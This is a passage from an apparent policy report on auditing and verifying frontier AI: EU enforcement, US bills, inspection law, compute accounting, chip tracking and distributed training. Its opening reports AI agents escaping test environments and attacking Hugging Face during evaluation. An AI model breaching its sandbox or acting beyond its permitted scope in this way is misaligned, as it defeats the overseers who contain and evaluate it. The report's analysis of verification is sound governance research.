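In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack and three breaches by Anthropic's models during tests. It had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. By 4 December it was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not publicly announced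 any evaluation under Article 92.

These cases will test the exemption for research. Several lawyers think the Act does not cover incidents during pre-release testing. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the Commission wins this argument, it will gain some authority over work done before release. If it loses, Article 92 will be much less useful for finding out what a developer does internally.

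According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself. Without them, its staff would depend on a developer's equipment even with full legal access.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way. The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

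Signatories agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and failed to find a suitable evaluator. After release, they must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and versions with the fewest safety restrictions.

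Evaluation teams must have appropriate access, information, computing resources and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, roughly four times what Apollo and the British institute had for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The wording on access is looser. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. A developer and an evaluator can therefore disagree in good faith about whether black-box access is enough.

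The Code also requires a signatory's safety framework to take into account models the company is developing or using, as well as those it has released. But the company prepares the framework and selects the evaluator. The Code gives that evaluator no separate right to check whether the framework has omitted a model.

### American statutes and bills

The first American laws on frontier AI rely mostly on publication and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main example. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, became similar to SB 53 after later amendments. The table compares both laws with two Californian bills as proposed in 2025 and with the federal FRONTIER Act bill, H.R. 9925.

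| Text | Whom it covers | Audit | What an auditor may demand | Reach beyond declared systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law) | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | None required | Nothing | Summaries of risks from internal use, which the developer writes |
| New York RAISE Act (law) | Large frontier developers, on nearly the same definition | None required | Nothing | No right to search |
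| California SB 813 (bill) | Developers that seek certification | Only for those that want the certificate | Whatever the certifying body's approved rules require | None without the developer's consent |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | AI auditors | None required; it sets rules for auditors | Nothing new | None |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Large frontier developers, with further duties for very large ones | Annual compliance audit, plus continuing assessment of the very large | A June draft offered full access to records, staff and systems | Decisions about internal use, as part of the developer's framework |

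SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that describes how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by reporting that none did. Developers must also send a state office summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, which give it some information about unreleased models. But the summaries are the developer's own account, and SB 53 gives the office no right to inspect the underlying evidence.

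Even the duty to report incidents is narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger it, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" around death, injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time. An auditor or regulator who relied on these reports would not have learned about one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

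The two Californian bills deal with the supply of auditors. Under SB 813, the state would designate private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. A developer that refused a certifying organisation access would risk losing its certificate. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, with a channel for reporting misconduct and limits on conflicts of interest. The bill could make audits more trustworthy, but it would not give auditors any new access.

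Illinois's SB 315 is a transparency measure, like the California and New York laws. All three require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Its author, who works for Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, complains that such laws leave developers "grading their own homework".

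Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit of whether they followed it. The framework would also have to cover how the company decides to use models internally, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

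Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would count as very large and would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the company's framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This fills a gap, because a company can pass a compliance audit by keeping very weak promises.

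Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the design partly because licensed organisations can adapt their methods as the technology changes, whereas detailed statutory standards would soon be out of date. But a developer would still hire its own verifier, which is a concern given the record of Gujarat's pollution auditors. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and an annual government review of whether the verifiers are independent and numerous enough. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models and considers private audits insufficient on their own.

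An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have required audits every six months. It would have given auditors full access to company records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Such access could have revealed an unlisted training run, but the auditor's job would have been to check compliance with the safety plan, not to look for omissions.

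The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its prospects were uncertain in the autumn. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December.

### Warrants and surprise visits

Any American law that sent inspectors into a developer's offices would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The leading case began in 1975, when a federal workplace safety inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho. The agency had picked the company through its selection process and had received no complaint about it. When the inspector said he had no warrant, the owner refused to let him into the working areas.

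In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court decided that the inspector needed a warrant if the owner refused consent. But the agency did not need evidence that the company had broken the law. It could instead show a judge that it had chosen the company under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the type of industry or the time since the last visit.

The Barlow's rule therefore allows random visits to AI developers, provided that a statute authorises them. The visits can also be unannounced, because a judge can issue the warrant without first notifying the company. Getting the warrant before arriving would matter greatly at a data centre, because if inspectors had to leave to get one, someone could stop a job and delete its logs before they returned.

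*New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars. Police inspected it without a warrant, under a state law meant to deter car theft, and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the industry was "closely regulated", so its owners could expect little privacy from inspectors. The Court also required that the government have a substantial interest in regulating the business, that warrantless inspections be necessary for the regulation to work, and that the law limit when, where and what inspectors can search.

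Frontier AI would probably meet the first of these conditions, and the ease of deleting files would help with the second. Congress could meet the third by drafting the law carefully. It would be harder to show that AI development is closely regulated at all. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four industries it had placed in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though they needed licences and had to follow many rules. Laws that mainly require AI developers to publish documents give developers a strong argument that they are no more closely regulated than hotels.

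A legislature that wanted surprise inspections soon would be safer relying on warrants than on the Burger exception. The case for warrantless inspections would become stronger if Congress later created a detailed licensing system for frontier training.

Using private verifiers could still raise the constitutional issue. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it does not bar an audit that a developer freely agrees to. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railway companies because the government had required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. A licensed verifier with a statutory right to search a developer's premises could well count as acting for the government too.

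## The case for declaring and inspecting compute

Contracts and statutes can give an auditor strong rights over a model, but they mostly rely on the developer to say which models exist. Some researchers would therefore base both layers of access on the thousands of chips that a large training run needs.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply chain for AI chips with the one for nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He thinks international rules on frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. His argument assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much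 less compelling if developers found far more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training over many small sites.

Baker and colleagues think AI chips are better for inspectors to track than electricity, datasets or algorithms. Electricity is hard to hide in large amounts but has many other uses. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space. AI chips are specialised and bulky, so inspectors can account for them with less intrusion into unrelated activities.

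### From located chips to a conclusion

Baker and colleagues are concerned with "large-scale" computing, by which they mean roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do in several months. They break down their two checks, of declared uses and for undeclared ones, into four claims that the inspector would try to establish:

- the declared jobs took place as described
- those jobs followed the rules
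- the declared clusters ran no other large jobs
- there are no other large clusters that someone could use to break the rules

If all four are true, there is no prohibited large-scale use, because every large job has to run on a cluster of chips and the inspector has accounted for every cluster. An inspector with baseline access to declared sites could determine everything except whether other clusters exist, which requires searching elsewhere.

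The reasoning is valid, but inspectors will never be certain of the premises. If an inspector is 90% confident in each of the four premises, and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 66% confident that all four are true (0.9^4). A violator could also split a job between a hidden cluster and a declared one so that neither part counts as large. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each check.

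Some rules would need fewer checks. To enforce a cap on how much compute a country owns, inspectors need declarations of ownership and must search for hidden clusters, but they don't need to check what the chips are doing.

None of this covers small jobs, such as stripping the safeguards from one copy of a model, so inspecting compute can't replace auditing models.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle support all four claims by itself.

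| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran, or chips that will not run unapproved jobs | Skilled attackers can probably defeat the features in current chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
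| Analog sensors | Power readings and similar measurements, to compare with the total declared work | Small jobs can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff about hidden clusters, false declarations or tampering | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies that reveal a violation nobody meant to disclose | Staff may lie convincingly |
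| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the inspected party's cooperation | Other countries find it hard to check |

Taps and sensors only provide information about the clusters they are attached to, so the two layers that use them also need a way to deal with hidden clusters, such as tracking chips from the factory to their destruction.

Having several layers helps because a violator has to defeat all of them. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). But the three layers that depend on people are unlikely to be independent, because a government could weaken all three at once by using a small, closely watched team. If those three always failed together, all six layers would miss a violation about 6% of the time (0.5^4).

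Keeping the team small would be difficult at present. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding the people who built and maintained the data centres. But they warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

The technical layers were far from ready when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. If the security features in existing chips proved inadequate, the owners might have to replace the chips. Buying 4 million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so an inspectorate that had to start work soon would depend heavily on them. Nobody knows how reliable they would be against a determined state.

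### Balancing the books

Compute accounting tests whether declared clusters ran large jobs that their owners did not report. The inspector estimates how much work the chips did in a given period and compares it with the declared jobs:

total work = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The total is

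100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the declared jobs add up to 95% of this, the missing 5% is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or the work of 5,000 of the chips for 90 days. That is above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk and not far below the 2 × 10^25 that Belfield gives for training GPT-4. A developer could therefore declare 95% of its compute and still hide a model that would fall under the EU's strictest duties. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by accounting alone, the inspector would have to account for about 97% of the compute.

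Larger fleets make this harder. With a million chips, a 5% gap is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds even California's threshold. Ruling out a run of 10^25 FLOP would require accounting for 99.7% of the work. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

A gap between declared and estimated compute is not proof of a hidden model. It could consist of crashed jobs, idle time or hundreds of small experiments that nobody had to report. It could also come from the inspector's estimate of utilisation, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Inspectors can count chips and measure how long they ran, but they can't read utilisation directly from a power meter. Baker and colleagues report that it varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. In the example, if utilisation was 42% rather than 40%, the chips did 5% more work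 than the inspector estimated, which is enough to hide the missing run.

Baker and colleagues consider three ways to deal with this. One is to count chip-hours and assume that the developer's software is efficient. The fleet in the example supplies 216 million chip-hours, and the inspector would calculate how many of them the declared jobs should have taken. An inspector who assumes 40% utilisation will wrongly suspect an honest developer that manages only 30%, because a quarter of its chip-hours will seem missing. But a developer that secretly reaches 45% could finish all its declared work with 11% of its chip-hours left over. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume a high but achievable efficiency, and offer technical help to developers that fall short of it.

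An inspector could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. Training software often repeats a calculation because this is quicker than storing the result and fetching it again, so chips may do more arithmetic than the model needs. The inspector would have to limit how much repetition a developer can claim, or the developer could pass off a hidden job as repeated work.

The inspector could also check whether the detailed pattern of power use or data traffic matches what the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues don't yet know whether a developer could complete a job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern.

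Compute also differs from uranium in what inspectors can remeasure. If the accounts at a nuclear plant don't balance, the IAEA can order a new measurement of the stock. Inspectors can recount chips too, but they can't remeasure last month's computing, so the meters have to be in place and protected against tampering before the period they are meant to cover.

For these reasons, Baker and colleagues think external measurement is suitable when a small share of undeclared compute would be tolerable. The same share becomes more dangerous as chips improve and developers learn to train capable models with less compute.

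### Four designs compared

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop AI from advancing much further until it is safe to continue, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Belfield makes a less drastic proposal for an International AI Agency that would monitor how well national governments regulate frontier developers.

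*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes and assesses how feasible an AI version of each would be. It takes no position on whether an equivalent agency for AI should exist. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, proposes a new treaty organisation that would monitor compute continuously and investigate anomalies.

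| Design | Declaration | Routine check | Wider right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; all training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, with larger ones banned | Monitoring of declared sites; inspectors approve each reported run | Challenge inspections, alongside countries' own intelligence work | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
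| Belfield | Large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign cloud jobs, reported to national governments | Anonymised usage reports and audits of data centres | International inspections, beginning with trials | National regulators, whose systems the agency certifies |
| Krawec | Full hardware inventories, if an authority exists to require them; voluntary reports until then | Comparing declarations with measurements and public information | No right of entry; a public database could reveal unreported activity | Depends on who adopts the tools |
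| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Data that operators volunteer | Continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud use, plus visits to the most important sites | Inspections that an anomaly or a state's request can open | A new treaty organisation, with some automatic triggers |

The MIRI draft sets the lowest threshold for declaring hardware, at 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it. Countries would have 120 days to move all clusters above the limit into declared facilities and register them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

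The low limit is meant to make hidden training too slow to be useful. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, or five years at a more realistic 40% utilisation. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years (16 / 3^3 ≈ 0.6), and inspectors would have to monitor individual chips. The draft would therefore also ban research into better training methods. The ban follows from their reasoning, but it makes the treaty, which they acknowledge already lacks political support, even harder to accept.

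A more practical flaw in the MIRI draft is that, on a plain reading, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of itself. The Executive Council must approve such inspections, and it takes new decisions only by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by denying the accused state a vote. The MIRI draft relies instead on the two powers watching each other with their own intelligence services, which would do little to reassure smaller countries that trust neither.

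Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some anomalies in compute data to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This addresses the political risk that seems to have kept states from using challenge inspections for chemical weapons. But someone must still decide how large an anomaly has to be to trigger an inspection, and governments would probably argue about that threshold as hard as they now argue about accusations. If a 5% gap were enough, honest developers with inefficient software would face repeated inspections, but a much higher threshold would miss training runs that matter.

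Krawec focuses more on what people could do soon. She rates a public database of AI news, research papers, patents and hardware shipments as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own version collects new material twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. She gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating.

Compute accounting needs the hardware inventory most, but Krawec rates it low because no central body exists that could demand it. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and this one seems too pessimistic if the inventory doesn't have to be international. A national legislature could require one from every large data centre in its territory. Belfield's usage reports would also be required at the national level. The agency he proposes would add outside pressure, because countries without a certified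 system of regulation could not import advanced chips.

### What the Uppsala treaty data can support

Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their design partly on a database of arms control agreements. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

Two-party treaties had the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

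These figures show what negotiators have been willing to accept, so they are reasonable evidence that an AI treaty with many members could have its own inspectorate, and that it would probably invest in cameras and sensors. But the precedent is weaker than the tenfold difference suggests. Institutional inspectors account for slightly less than half of the multilateral cases and 4.9% of the two-party ones, which is at most four mechanisms because the whole set contains only 99.

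The figures also count what treaties provide for, not the violations inspectors found, so they are not evidence that institutions or remote monitoring catch more cheating. Negotiators may have chosen remote monitoring because it suited the activity. The nuclear test ban's network of 337 facilities, for instance, is designed to detect explosions, which are much easier to notice from a distance than a training run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also say that states have historically not requested challenge inspections of violators with powerful allies. This may be right, but the article gives no figures for it.

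All ten clauses that forbid interference with another country's surveillance by satellite or similar means are in two-party treaties. Drafters of an AI treaty with many members would find no precedent in the data for protecting such surveillance of data centres.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that AI chips have more civilian uses than the weapons in their database, and that AI inspectors would be harder to recruit. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

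### Treaty inspectors, private auditors and cloud providers

A treaty inspectorate would mainly look for unreported large clusters or training runs in a country, while a private auditor checks whether one company's models and practices are as safe as the company claims. Inspectors who confirmed that a data centre ran only declared jobs might learn almost nothing about how well the resulting model refuses dangerous requests.

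An auditor could check a developer's list of clusters against the inspectorate's register, an independent source that current contracts do not provide. In return, an auditor who reads training logs might notice a suspicious job too small to show up in the totals. The auditor could report it to the inspectorate only if the law or the contract allowed it, and developers would resist if the inspectors included citizens of a rival power. Governments would probably act as intermediaries, as the US Commerce Department does when the IAEA visits American companies.

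An auditor can also do compute accounting without a treaty, and in some ways the job is easier. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for a case in which a state, its chip designers and its cloud companies collude to deceive the inspector. A single company seldom has that much help, so its auditor can often rely on records from outside suppliers. The auditor may also be able to measure the chips' work with their built-in counters, which would remove much of the uncertainty about utilisation. The developer still operates the machines, so the auditor would have to check that nobody had altered the readings.

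Cloud providers could take over several duties from developers. They know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they usually charge by the chip-hour. A law could require them to register their clusters, verify their customers' identities, keep usage records and report very large jobs. Belfield built on American reporting duties of this kind as they stood in 2024. Baker and colleagues add that a provider is likely to notice a violation on its own machines before an international inspector does, so its failure to report one could be a sign that it was involved.

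This works less well when a customer uses several providers. If the law required reports of jobs above 10^25 FLOP, a customer could split 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of work equally between two providers, and neither would have to report it. A regulator would need to collect usage records from all providers and add up each customer's total. Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, and other developers have their own data centres. When the company that trains the model also owns the chips, the provider's report comes from the developer itself, so the auditor still needs records from someone else.

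## Can undeclared chips and data centres be found?

Every proposal for inspecting compute assumes that someone can find chips their owner has not declared. Critics of the nuclear comparison doubt this, and doubt that finding the chips would prove much. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why AI is unlike nuclear technology. First, AI has ordinary uses in almost every industry, whereas nuclear fission matters politically mainly because it can make a bomb. Second, AI has no scarce ingredient, like enriched uranium, that a few suppliers could withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have got them past American export controls, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms let developers use fewer. Third, one old bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas a slightly better AI model is only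 slightly more useful.

The article describes nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. The article proposes building on existing bodies instead, such as those that set international standards for aviation and telecommunications.

Brundage is more hopeful in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He likes the idea of such an agency and thinks chip supply is much easier to watch than nuclear supply, because it depends on one leading chipmaker, TSMC, and one maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, ASML. But he expects a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, each of which costs billions of dollars, but the largest 100 would be much harder and the largest 1,000 harder still. He also worries about breakout time, the delay between deciding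 to break the rules and getting the result. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep this at about a year. With AI, some dangerous changes might take hours or even seconds, although Brundage thinks the most dangerous might still take months.

The AI Frontiers article is mainly about stopping a technology from spreading, which is more than an auditor has to do. An auditor can accept chips anywhere in the world as long as their owners report them. The article's other points still matter, because smuggling puts chips in unreported places, and an auditor can infer little about an owner's intentions from a chip with many uses.

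### What finding a chip proves

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose two measures that help explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to see more before they can judge. If the technology is widely used, inspections are likely to reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Inspection is hardest when both problems occur, because states then need the most intrusive checks and have the most reason to refuse them.

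*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this work to AI. Missiles in silos are large, stay in one place and look different from civilian equipment, so satellites can count them. Biotechnology is at the other extreme, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places AI clusters between the two, though they do not fit neatly. A cluster is an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and thousands of specialised chips, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

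A large AI cluster is therefore hard to hide, like a missile silo, but once inspectors find it they can't easily tell what it is for, as with a fermenter. An IAEA inspector who discovers an undeclared enrichment plant already has most of the evidence of a violation, because such a plant has few uses and the state had a duty to declare it. But a drug company or a weather service might have good reasons to own 5,000 AI chips, so an inspector who finds them still has to establish what they are used for.

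A declared list of chips and their locations stays accurate until someone moves, adds or removes chips, and an inspector can check it by counting. A declaration of what the chips are doing can become false within minutes if the operator loads different software, so an inspector needs records covering the whole period, or workload checks while the machines are running.

Lawmakers can partly restore the simpler question by requiring owners to register every cluster above a certain size, whatever its purpose. An unregistered cluster is then a violation in itself, so inspectors don't have to prove what it was for. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach with its limit of 16 chips.

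A low registration threshold makes more hidden clusters illegal, but it also requires many more innocent owners to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. By the same estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. These figures include data centres with no AI chips, so fewer would have to register, but they show how quickly the inspectorate's work would grow as the threshold falls.

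### Chips that leave the records

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling since then is the best available evidence of how well governments and manufacturers can track chips that buyers badly want.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI chips and data centres, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

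Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. For the first, it started from indictments and press investigations, which alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or left legal channels. It adjusted that figure for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handled, and got 700,000.

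The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, a wide range that mostly reflects how little is known.

Other estimates are broadly similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, but thought it could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This agreement adds less support than it appears to, because the ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS one and Epoch AI's grey-market model also draws on CNAS.

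Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not prove smuggling, since two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons.

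If they were all in one place, 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill six clusters of 100,000, but many of the chips seem to have gone to separate buyers. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

Critics are right that export controls on chips have leaked badly, but those leaks are a poor guide to how well a register would work. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so the Chinese government had no reason to help enforce the controls. It would have a reason if it joined an agreement. Export controls also focus on the sale, whereas a register would track each chip for its whole life. Even so, if buyers and sellers are willing to falsify documents for profit, a developer or government trying to hide a major AI programme would be too.

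### Following the chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that verifiers should focus more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and several can work together on one training run, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Verifiers would locate every chip once, through declarations and inspections or as it leaves the factory, and then keep it under observation.

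The low-tech method is to send inspectors to count the chips in each data centre and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. This could begin immediately, but it requires access to every site.

The alternative is a chip that helps to prove its own location. Trusted servers around the world send it a challenge and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most

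200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

Comparing the chip's response times to several servers narrows the area where it could be. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method therefore gives only a rough location, which suits owners who want to keep a site's address secret.

The main weakness of location checks is the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies. Someone who extracted the key could sign replies from another place and make the chip appear to be there. Scher and Thiergart think location checks probably need better protection against tampering than existing chips have. Manufacturers could build this protection into new chips or add a second processor beside old ones.

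If every new chip were registered, the search for hidden chips would mostly be a search for old ones, whose share of the total would shrink quite quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the amount of new AI computing capacity sold was doubling every nine months. If total compute grows at the same rate, a register of only new chips would cover about half the world's AI compute after nine months and seven-eighths after 27. The untracked chips would still work, however, and better training methods would let their owners do more with them.

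### One training run on several sites

A search for large buildings could miss a training run spread across many small ones. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, so they need extremely fast connections and usually share a building. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) reduces this need by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes.

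*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives bandwidth figures for a 5-billion-parameter model split between two data centres. With one-second training steps, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time requires a link of 183 gigabits per second with the standard method and 3 gigabits per second with the new one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a larger test of the new method, in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions matched single-site training on standard benchmarks.

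Which internet-based run is the largest depends on the measure. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by tokens by six to estimate the compute:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

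Orion-100B is larger by number of parameters. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls it the largest such run over the open internet that he knows of, but he is describing an early run by his own company, not a finished model. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the run used only 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, in five American data centres. At the efficiency Cruz claims, those chips would need about 70 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. A rival claim came in June 2025, when the developers of a method called DiLoCoX said they had trained a 107-billion-parameter model over links of one gigabit a second, as Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 418*.

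All these runs are small by frontier standards. The largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. But in January, Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 439* that their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI thinks this is technically feasible but would take an astounding amount of resources.

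A training run below the frontier can still matter to a regulator. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B, a gap that roughly one more year of growth at that rate would close. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that splitting a large run across small sites is feasible but inefficient. He recommends countering it with whistleblower programmes, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration rules based on chips' memory as well as their speed.

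Large developers may also spread training across several sites because no single place has enough electricity, but this does little to hide the training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10,000 MW training run. Divided among 40 sites, it would still draw 250 MW at each, and every site would be easy to see.

Small sites are harder to see from above, but using many of them creates other evidence, because each one needs a building, electricity, deliveries and people to repair the machines. Baker and colleagues say a verifier must rule out large, decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

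### Ways to search

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for detecting forbidden data centres or training runs. A country can use five of them without its rival's permission: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five require either access to sites or special features in the chips.

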